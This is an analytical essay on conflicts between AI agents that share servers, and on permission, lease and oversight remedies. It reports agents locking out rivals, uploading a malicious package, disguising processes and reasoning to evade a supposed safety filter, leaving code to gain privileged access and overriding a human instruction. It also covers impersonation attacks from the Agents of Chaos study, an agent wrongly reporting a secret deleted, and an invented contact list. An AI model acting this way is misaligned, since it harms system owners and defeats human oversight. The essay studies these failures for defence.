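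Evidence from outside the experiment supports this explanation. In a review of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, Anthropic found recurring "recklessness", which it defined as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which most Python software is installed. If agents behave recklessly without a rival, misreading a rival's motives can't be the whole cause.

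Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 adds that Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, at a somewhat higher rate than Opus 4.8. In some cases, measurements of the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware of breaking the rules as it acted. A model can apparently know that an action is wrong and still be good at resolving the conflict later, which fits the runs in which Mythos 5 agents locked out their rivals and then reversed the lockouts.

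These results also help to explain Anthropic's remark that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action more quickly. A model that is better at administering a server can repair it or lock out another agent faster. Jeremiah Fowler of Black Hills Information Security told TechRadar that agents could make thousands of decisions before a security team noticed anything unusual. Krell said that people in the same situation would send a message and take days to resolve the matter, whereas agents have no cooling-off period, a comparison that is plausible but untested.

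Anderson worries that training could make conflicts more common. Developers may train agents on competitive tasks or to resist manipulation by other agents. Either might make an agent more committed to its current goal and less willing to accept correction. Developers might also reward each agent in a group for its own contribution, which would give agents a reason to claim credit or hide their work from one another. These are predictions about future training and don't explain what happened in Anthropic's experiment.

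Two changes to the experiment would help separate the explanations. Researchers could tell the agents at the start that two colleagues have different orders. If the sabotage stopped, the agents had fought mainly because they misunderstood the situation, but if it continued, persistence would be the better explanation. Researchers could also instruct the agents to stop and ask whenever someone else changes the server. Anthropic doesn't report trying either change.

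### How much the rates reveal about real deployments

The most important objection to the experiment is that Anthropic built the conflict into it. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that researchers assigned the contradictory tasks and granted the root access, and argues that the two rarely occur together in normal use. The experiment's rates therefore don't show how often such conflicts arise outside it. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, told TechRadar that conflict is foreseeable when agents have competing objectives and the means to act on them.

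A rough formula shows what is missing:

Forced conflicts per month = shared workspaces × share with clashing orders × share of clashes that end by force

Suppose a company starts 10,000 shared workspaces a month, using a model that ends 60% of clashes by force. If one workspace in 1,000 has clashing orders, the company can expect six forced conflicts a month. If one in 100,000 does, it can expect about one every 17 months. Only the 60% comes from the experiment. The number of forced conflicts depends much more on the share of workspaces with clashing orders, which nobody has published.

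There is a little evidence on how many agents have too much access. In a July 2026 survey by VentureBeat, which Hyrax cites, 65% of companies said they restricted agents' permissions while the agents were running, so roughly a third may not. But an agent can have broad permissions without having root access to a shared machine.

The claim that the two conditions rarely occur together is also only a guess. People give contradictory orders fairly often, for example when two managers ask two teams to fix the same system in different ways. A company may also create the conflict by accident, as Anthropic has already done.

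### A conflict that nobody planned

Two months before Anthropic published the experiment, its June system card described an unplanned conflict between Mythos 5 agents. Anthropic had used automated monitoring to review most of the model's internal use, including everyday work and test runs. In one case, agents were assigned mathematics problems. A fault in the scaffold sometimes started several of them in the same work directory, where they shared files, software tools and a rate limit.

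Many of these agents stopped the processes of agents they shared resources with, and tried to keep their own from being stopped. Some wrote background programs to stop duplicate processes automatically. Others disguised their own processes or started decoys.

Some agents also mistook attacks by other agents for the work of a safety filter, which did not exist. They believed it was reading their reasoning and shutting them down when it found certain keywords, so they began to disguise their vocabulary. Hiding their reasoning in this way could make later problems harder for people to detect.

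This case partly answers the objection to the experiment. Nobody wrote contradictory orders, and one agent can solve a mathematics problem without preventing another from solving a different one. The agents got in each other's way only because they used the same files and the same limited service. A company is much more likely to launch two agents in the wrong folder than to order three rewrites of one backend.

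The case also suggests that removing root access would not prevent every conflict. On most systems, programs that run under the same user account can stop one another without administrative rights. The card doesn't specify which accounts the mathematics agents used, or mention any agent locking another out or revoking its permissions. The agents fought over processes and resources, so their conflict resembles the middle of Anthropic's experiment more than its end.

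Anthropic calls such conflicts "very rare" and says it observed only one instance. It includes them among behaviours found in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and says they were rarer than most of the others, but gives no separate rate. The low figure is less reassuring than it sounds because the denominator includes every response by agents that shared a workspace with nobody and so had no one to fight. A company needs to know how often agents fight when they do share a workspace, and in the single known instance many of them did.

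The August post says that a behaviour seen in real-world deployment inspired the experiment. Anthropic may have meant the mathematics case, since the card uses the same name for it, "multiagent turf wars". But the post doesn't identify the behaviour, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has seen another case.

### Other disputes over what agents may do

The same system card describes two cases in which Mythos 5 exceeded its permissions without any conflict between agents. In one, a subagent wanted to edit a job that was already running. Both the subagent and its supervisor had noted that a human had told them not to, but the subagent cited an instruction from its supervisor as approval. The job's owner lost control of it, much as two of the users did in the contest between Mythos 5 agents.

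In the other case, Mythos 5 lacked permission to edit files it needed during a test of its abilities. It left code that would give the model access if a more privileged account later ran it, and it told the user what it had done. Anthropic found workarounds of this kind in fewer than 0.001% of monitored responses. Still, an agent that has limited permissions when a conflict begins may try to obtain more.

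*Agents of Chaos*, the two-week laboratory study by Shapira, Bau and colleagues, is the nearest independent comparison, although it didn't document agents fighting over access. Its eleven cases included agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners, carried out destructive actions on a system and blocked a service. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. The study shows that an agent can be wrong about who has the right to instruct it. An agent that makes this mistake on a shared server could bring in a conflict from outside.

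An attacker might also provoke a conflict deliberately. Krell told TechRadar that someone could manipulate a shared environment until an agent interprets it as hostile, then let the agent do the damage. For example, an intruder might delete one agent's files and make it look as though another agent did it. Krell gave no real case of such an attack, but the agents in Anthropic's experiment quickly assumed hostility on much less evidence.

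Agents worked together instead of fighting in the best-known real incidents: the attack on Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5. Anderson describes both as unsanctioned coordination but warns developers not to treat collusion as the only danger.

One likely reason for the difference is that only some of the agents hindered one another's work. An OpenAI agent that shared a working method did not make its own test any harder. The mathematics agents, however, were using up one another's rate limit, and the migration agents were trying to make the same server run three different programs. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest checking before launch whether one agent can finish its task only by undoing another's.

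## Dividing work, access and authority within a swarm

A check before launch can prevent some conflicts. For the rest, a company can set up accounts, permissions and responsibilities to limit the damage agents can do to one another. Most of these measures are older than AI agents, and all of them have drawbacks.

### Separate accounts and narrow permissions

Most of the other measures depend on giving every agent its own account. If forty agents share one account and one of them deletes a database, the log doesn't show which one did it, and the company can stop that agent only by shutting out all forty.

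*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends giving each running agent a lasting ID and linking it to a named person responsible for it. It also advises against letting an agent use its owner's login. The work involved is mostly upkeep, because a company with 10,000 agents needs software to create the accounts, record who owns them and close them when the agents' work ends.

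Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its task needs. An agent that writes tests for a payment program might have permission to read the program but not to change it. The operating system then blocks any change the agent attempts, whatever its reasons. But someone has to predict what access each task requires, and an agent that lacks a permission it needs will either stop or look for a way around the restriction.

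An agent can get around limits on its access by asking another agent for help. Suppose an agent that can't open salary records asks the payroll agent for them, and the payroll agent treats the request as approved. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent delegating a task pass on only the permissions needed for that task. They also recommend that the system recheck a person's authorisation at every sensitive action, which slows the work slightly.

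Short-lived credentials limit how long a mistake can last. A credential is a password, key or digital token that proves an account's right to do something. If it expires after 15 minutes, the agent has to request another, and the system can refuse. Expiry also cuts off background programs left running after the agent that wrote them has finished. Renewing credentials for 10,000 agents takes only about 11 requests a second. However, if the server that issues the credentials fails, the whole swarm stops within 15 minutes.

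### Taking turns with leases

Two agents may have good reason to change the same file. A lease gives one of them the exclusive right to change it for a limited time.

The agent requests the lease from a server, which grants it if no other agent holds it. Each lease comes with a number, one higher than the last. The agent attaches this number to every change it makes, and the system that stores the file rejects any change whose number is lower than the highest it has received. Without this rule, an agent could stall for a few minutes, lose its lease to another agent, and then overwrite the new holder's work with a late change.

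If an agent holding a lease crashes, the lease expires and another agent can take over. With ten-minute leases, a crashed agent can block the others for up to ten minutes. Ten-second leases cut that to ten seconds, but 1,000 agents holding leases would then send at least 100 renewals a second. Agents can also block each other if each holds a file that the other needs. This deadlock ends when a lease eventually expires, and requiring all agents to request files in the same order prevents it.

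Leases don't determine which agent's work should be kept. An agent that may renew its lease indefinitely can also keep a file to itself without breaking any rule.

### Deciding between goals

Each goal needs one owner, a person with the final say. If two managers control which programming language a service uses, they can give their agents conflicting instructions without noticing that they disagree. A single owner can become a bottleneck, so the company also needs a deputy for when that person is away.

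Goal ownership makes it possible to check for contradictions before launch. Whoever starts an agent states which resource it will change and what the result should be, and a program compares this with the active goals for the same resource. For example, a goal to write the backend in Rust would fail the check if another active goal were to write it in Go.

*Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) describes two conflicting instructions in a mobile network. One requires the data rate in a cell, the area an antenna serves, to stay below 5 megabits per second, while the other requires more than 8. No plan can satisfy both, so the system should refuse the request, return it to its owner or apply a priority rule.

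Many conflicts are hard to find by comparing instructions. Janz and colleagues describe an agent that tilts an antenna to improve coverage while a power-saving feature undoes the improvement. Each action looks reasonable by itself, and the two affect different equipment. To catch such cases, Janz and colleagues suggest trying combinations of actions in a simulation of the network, then checking the real effects and returning to the last working configuration if necessary. However, a simulation is expensive to build and can fail to predict what the real system would do.

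The last measure is a rule for when agents should stop and ask a human. The rule should depend on an event that software can detect. For example, if another account overwrites an agent's work twice, the scaffold could suspend the agent's right to make changes and send a question to the goal's owner. "Ask when unsure" is too vague, because agents in a conflict may be sure they are right.

Answering agents' questions takes people's time. If 1,000 agents each ask one question a day and each answer takes five minutes, the total is about 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend setting a maximum review load per person. When the queue exceeds it, the company slows the agents, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. They also suggest putting known errors in the queue to check whether reviewers still catch them.

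### The three-language migration with leases

Suppose a company repeated Anthropic's migration experiment, with three agents rewriting one backend in different languages, but gave them no administrative rights. Each agent would have an ordinary account and its own folder. Only a deployment program could change the live version, and it would accept a new version only from the agent holding a one-hour lease. Anthropic hasn't reported such a run, so the table below is inferred from how permissions and leases work.

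| Step | With administrative rights | With ordinary accounts and a lease |
|---|---|---|
| Write a new version | Possible | Possible |
| Replace the live version | Possible at any time | Possible only with the lease |
| Stop another agent's programs | Possible | Blocked |
| Create files under another agent's account | Possible | Blocked |
| Lock another agent's account | Possible | Blocked |
| Disagree about the language | Possible | Possible |

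Separate accounts would also remove the reason for some of the deception. In Anthropic's experiment, an Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's watchdog (a program that monitors other programs) wouldn't stop it. If the agents had separate accounts, the watchdog couldn't stop the Rust program anyway.

The agents still disagree about the language. If they take turns, the backend could change language every hour, which is far better than several restarts a minute but still not something any company wants. If the agents can renew their leases without limit, the first one to get the lease can keep the backend in its chosen language. The other two are locked out as effectively as if someone had closed their accounts, though they can still work in their own folders.

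A goal owner has to settle this disagreement. If there were a check before launch, the owner would choose a language then, and the other two agents would never start.

The arrangement also has technical gaps. An agent could fill the server's disk, flood the lease server with requests, or find a vulnerability that gives it administrative rights. It could also hide instructions in its new version, which the deployment program would then run with greater privileges, much as Mythos 5 once left code for a more privileged account. The deployment program should therefore run the agents' code under an account with no special rights.

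### Whom agents obey

A rule that agents must defer to an owner works only if the agents can tell who the owner is. *Agents of Chaos* contains the most detailed evidence on this. In the study, which took place in February 2026, twenty researchers probed six agents with real tools, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a designated owner and ran on its own virtual machine through OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants.

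The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. One researcher, claiming to be short of time, got an agent called Ash to give him a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number, but when asked for the whole email that contained it, provided the email with the number included.

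Impersonation also worked. A researcher changed his display name to match that of Ash's owner, Chris. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash detected that the account still had the researcher's permanent ID and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash accepted him as Chris and followed his instructions to delete its memory and configuration files and give him administrative access.

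In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the group's chat server and to save a link to it. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added a list of banned members. Ash removed those members, who included some of the researchers. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked. Ash at first refused about half of the instructions the researcher planted in the document, but followed all of them once he reworded them.

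Ash's most destructive mistake shows that withholding a narrow permission can make things worse if the agent still has a broader one. A researcher who was not its owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its entire email set-up. It reported the secret as deleted, although the email was still on the provider's server. Ash had asked for confirmation before the wipe, but it asked the researcher instead of its owner, Chris. A rule that tells an agent to stop and ask therefore has to name the person to ask.

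The agents also resisted many attacks. One rejected more than 14 variations on fake system commands and claims of special authority. Another refused to edit stored emails directly, even though it could access the storage. In a third case, one agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like an attempt to map their files. The agent that received the warning said it would stop complying, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this decision in its memory files.

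These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. The researchers were trying to cause failures, and they had ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people message an agent directly. Some of the agents had administrative rights. A company that followed the advice would prevent several of these attacks, but its own employees could still give an agent instructions they had no authority to give.

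### Authority in a prompt and authority in the system

Shapira and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is how language models receive instructions. Commands and data arrive as tokens in the same context, so a model can't reliably verify who wrote them. A line in the prompt that names the owner is also text, and anyone who can imitate the owner can use the owner's authority. After a researcher pressured Ash into agreeing to leave the chat server, one message from the real Chris reversed the decision, but Ash obeyed messages from the fake Chris just as readily.

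Authority assigned in a prompt can have little effect even without an impostor, as with the chief executive that made little difference in Anthropic's game-building swarms. Agents may also disregard humans. In AI Village, a public experiment described by Reid and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in 2025. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, which the group took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The search ended only when a human stepped in, and the organisers eventually banned o3.

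A company can give a chief agent real power by making it the only account that can merge code and letting it suspend other agents. The others then have to consider its decisions, but the chief may not keep up with their work. If it needs five minutes to review each pull request, it can review 144 in twelve hours, whereas Anthropic's swarm of 80 Opus 4.6 agents opened 980.

The chief's mistakes also spread. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a system in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors.

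Janz and colleagues consider a central arbiter dependable and easy to understand, but they don't expect it to handle many agents with different goals. They suggest strong central control within small areas and lighter coordination between them. In a software project, one chief might direct the ten agents that work on the payment system, and other groups would send them requests in a fixed format. This seems more promising than one chief for eighty agents, though nobody appears to have compared the two.

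Little evidence comes from teams that run many coding agents. Reid and colleagues quote GitHub's engineers, who blamed unreliable coordination on "missing structure, not model capability". The engineers were criticising agents that send each other free-form text. A company can instead have its agents fill in a form with required fields.

Other writers, in two opinion pieces, doubt that agents should copy human organisations at all. In *The Agent Org Chart Was Wrong, But So Was I*, modelsdothings discusses Gas Town, a system that runs many coding agents, and argues that such systems succeed by trying many things in parallel and checking the results. In *Agentic swarms are an org-chart delusion*, Westenberg (2026) complains that companies which put humans in charge of layers of agents have "reinvented middle management".

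Fixed jobs and reporting lines may be less useful to agents than to people, and Anthropic offers a reason. People hold long meetings before they start work partly because doing the wrong work wastes a lot of effort. For an agent, explaining a task takes about as much effort as doing it, and a company can copy an agent or give it a new role whenever it likes. This argument doesn't apply to access rights, because a server can run only one version of a program, however easily agents produce new ones.

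Enforcing limits on who can approve changes gives little protection if agents can persuade or exhaust the person who has that power. Anderson mentions an incident in which Anthropic agents coordinated while pressuring an open-source maintainer to merge malware.

### Official and institutional guidance

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the two most thorough guides. Its 2025 framework, by Reid and colleagues, covers companies that control all their own agents. It explains how to identify and analyse failures, but not how to treat them. Its main advice is to test in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing the harm that a mistake could do. The framework concentrates on unreliable agents and has little on deceptive ones. This was reasonable at the time, but a year later Anthropic's agents disguised their sabotage programs.

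The institute's August 2026 report adds specific controls and sorts deployments by whether one company, several companies under shared rules, or nobody in particular governs the agents. Reid and colleagues warn that a company can move from one group to another by accident. A customer-service agent may look like an internal system until customers start sending their own agents, which the company can't suspend or reconfigure. The same institute wrote both guides, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

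The paper by Janz and colleagues is an internet draft, a working document for discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit one, and this draft expires on 12 December 2026. It covers conflict between agents in more detail than the Australian report does. Janz and colleagues point out that an existing proposal for network-management agents defines how the agents communicate but barely covers what happens when two of them disagree.

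The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to *Agents of Chaos*, its priorities include agent identity, authorisation and security. These are sensible given how easily the researchers impersonated Ash's owner, but a company can't work out from them how to set up its accounts.

Much of this advice is based on analogies with other fields. Reid and colleagues take least privilege, audit trails and separation of duties from the management of human organisations. They base their limits on reviewers' workloads on research into how people supervise automated systems. Janz and colleagues take priority rules and turn-taking from telecommunications and report no tests with AI agents. Leases have long been used in ordinary computing, but there appear to be no published trials comparing the same swarm with and without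 them.

The advice to use structured messages and verified identities has more direct support. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. That supports using structured messages, although the study did not test whether they reduce such failures. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash caught an impostor when it checked a permanent account ID but missed him when it relied on a display name. This supports verifying identities, but the evidence comes from a single agent.

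Analogies have some value, since an operating system can deny an agent access to a file without anyone having to predict how the agent will behave. They are weaker for measures that depend on an agent's cooperation or a person's attention, so those measures most need testing.

### Whether to limit the size of swarms

Tom Davenport, who writes about technology and management, called in September 2026 for a ban on swarms too large for people to follow. According to Shimabukuro (2026), he had already asked what happens to the people who supervise agents. Accenture and the Wharton School raised a similar concern in a joint report in March. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not'*, summarises the report's finding as people falling behind the machines they run.

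The case for a ban is that supervision can fail before anyone notices. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers who face too many requests start to trust the system, approve requests by reflex and gradually lose the skill to judge its work. The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the swarm. Three agents form 3 pairs, 80 form 3,160, and 10,000 form almost 50 million. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face, which shows that even a leading AI company can lose track of a swarm.

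Others see these as familiar problems with known remedies. Janz and colleagues write that "None of this is new to telecommunications", where engineers standardised ways to coordinate competing automatic functions years before today's AI agents. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *AI & Humans* that management lessons from earlier decades still apply to teams that mix people and AI. On this view, a company should fix its permissions instead of limiting how many agents it runs.

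Shared files, overloaded servers and excessive access are largely familiar problems with known remedies, but some of those remedies assume that failures are independent. In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that computers exchanging ordinary messages can be sure of reaching agreement only if fewer than a third of them misbehave. A group of ten can therefore tolerate three faulty members. If all ten agents run on one model and the same text misleads them all, the guarantee no longer holds. Agents may also look for ways around access restrictions that stop them from finishing a task, which conventional programs don't usually do.

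A ban based on size alone would miss its target. Ten thousand agents that work on separate machines and never communicate may be easier to follow than three with administrative rights on one server. A limit based on supervision makes more sense:

Largest swarm = (reviewers × reviews each can do per day) / reviews each agent needs per day

Five reviewers who can each handle 60 decisions a day could supervise 100 agents that each need three reviews a day. If automatic rules safely cleared nine in ten of those decisions, they could supervise 1,000 agents. This depends on the rules being safe, because the calculation counts only decisions that reach a reviewer. It leaves out harm that arises from many individually acceptable actions, such as a thousand agents each sending a reasonable number of requests to the same server.

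Reid and colleagues recommend capping how many agents can run at once and giving reviewers the authority to stop agents and reverse their actions. A company can raise the cap in stages, for example from 10 agents to 50, and lower it again if reviewers miss test errors planted in their queue. A cap is less drastic than a ban and easier to enforce, but it relies on companies to limit themselves when their competitors may not.
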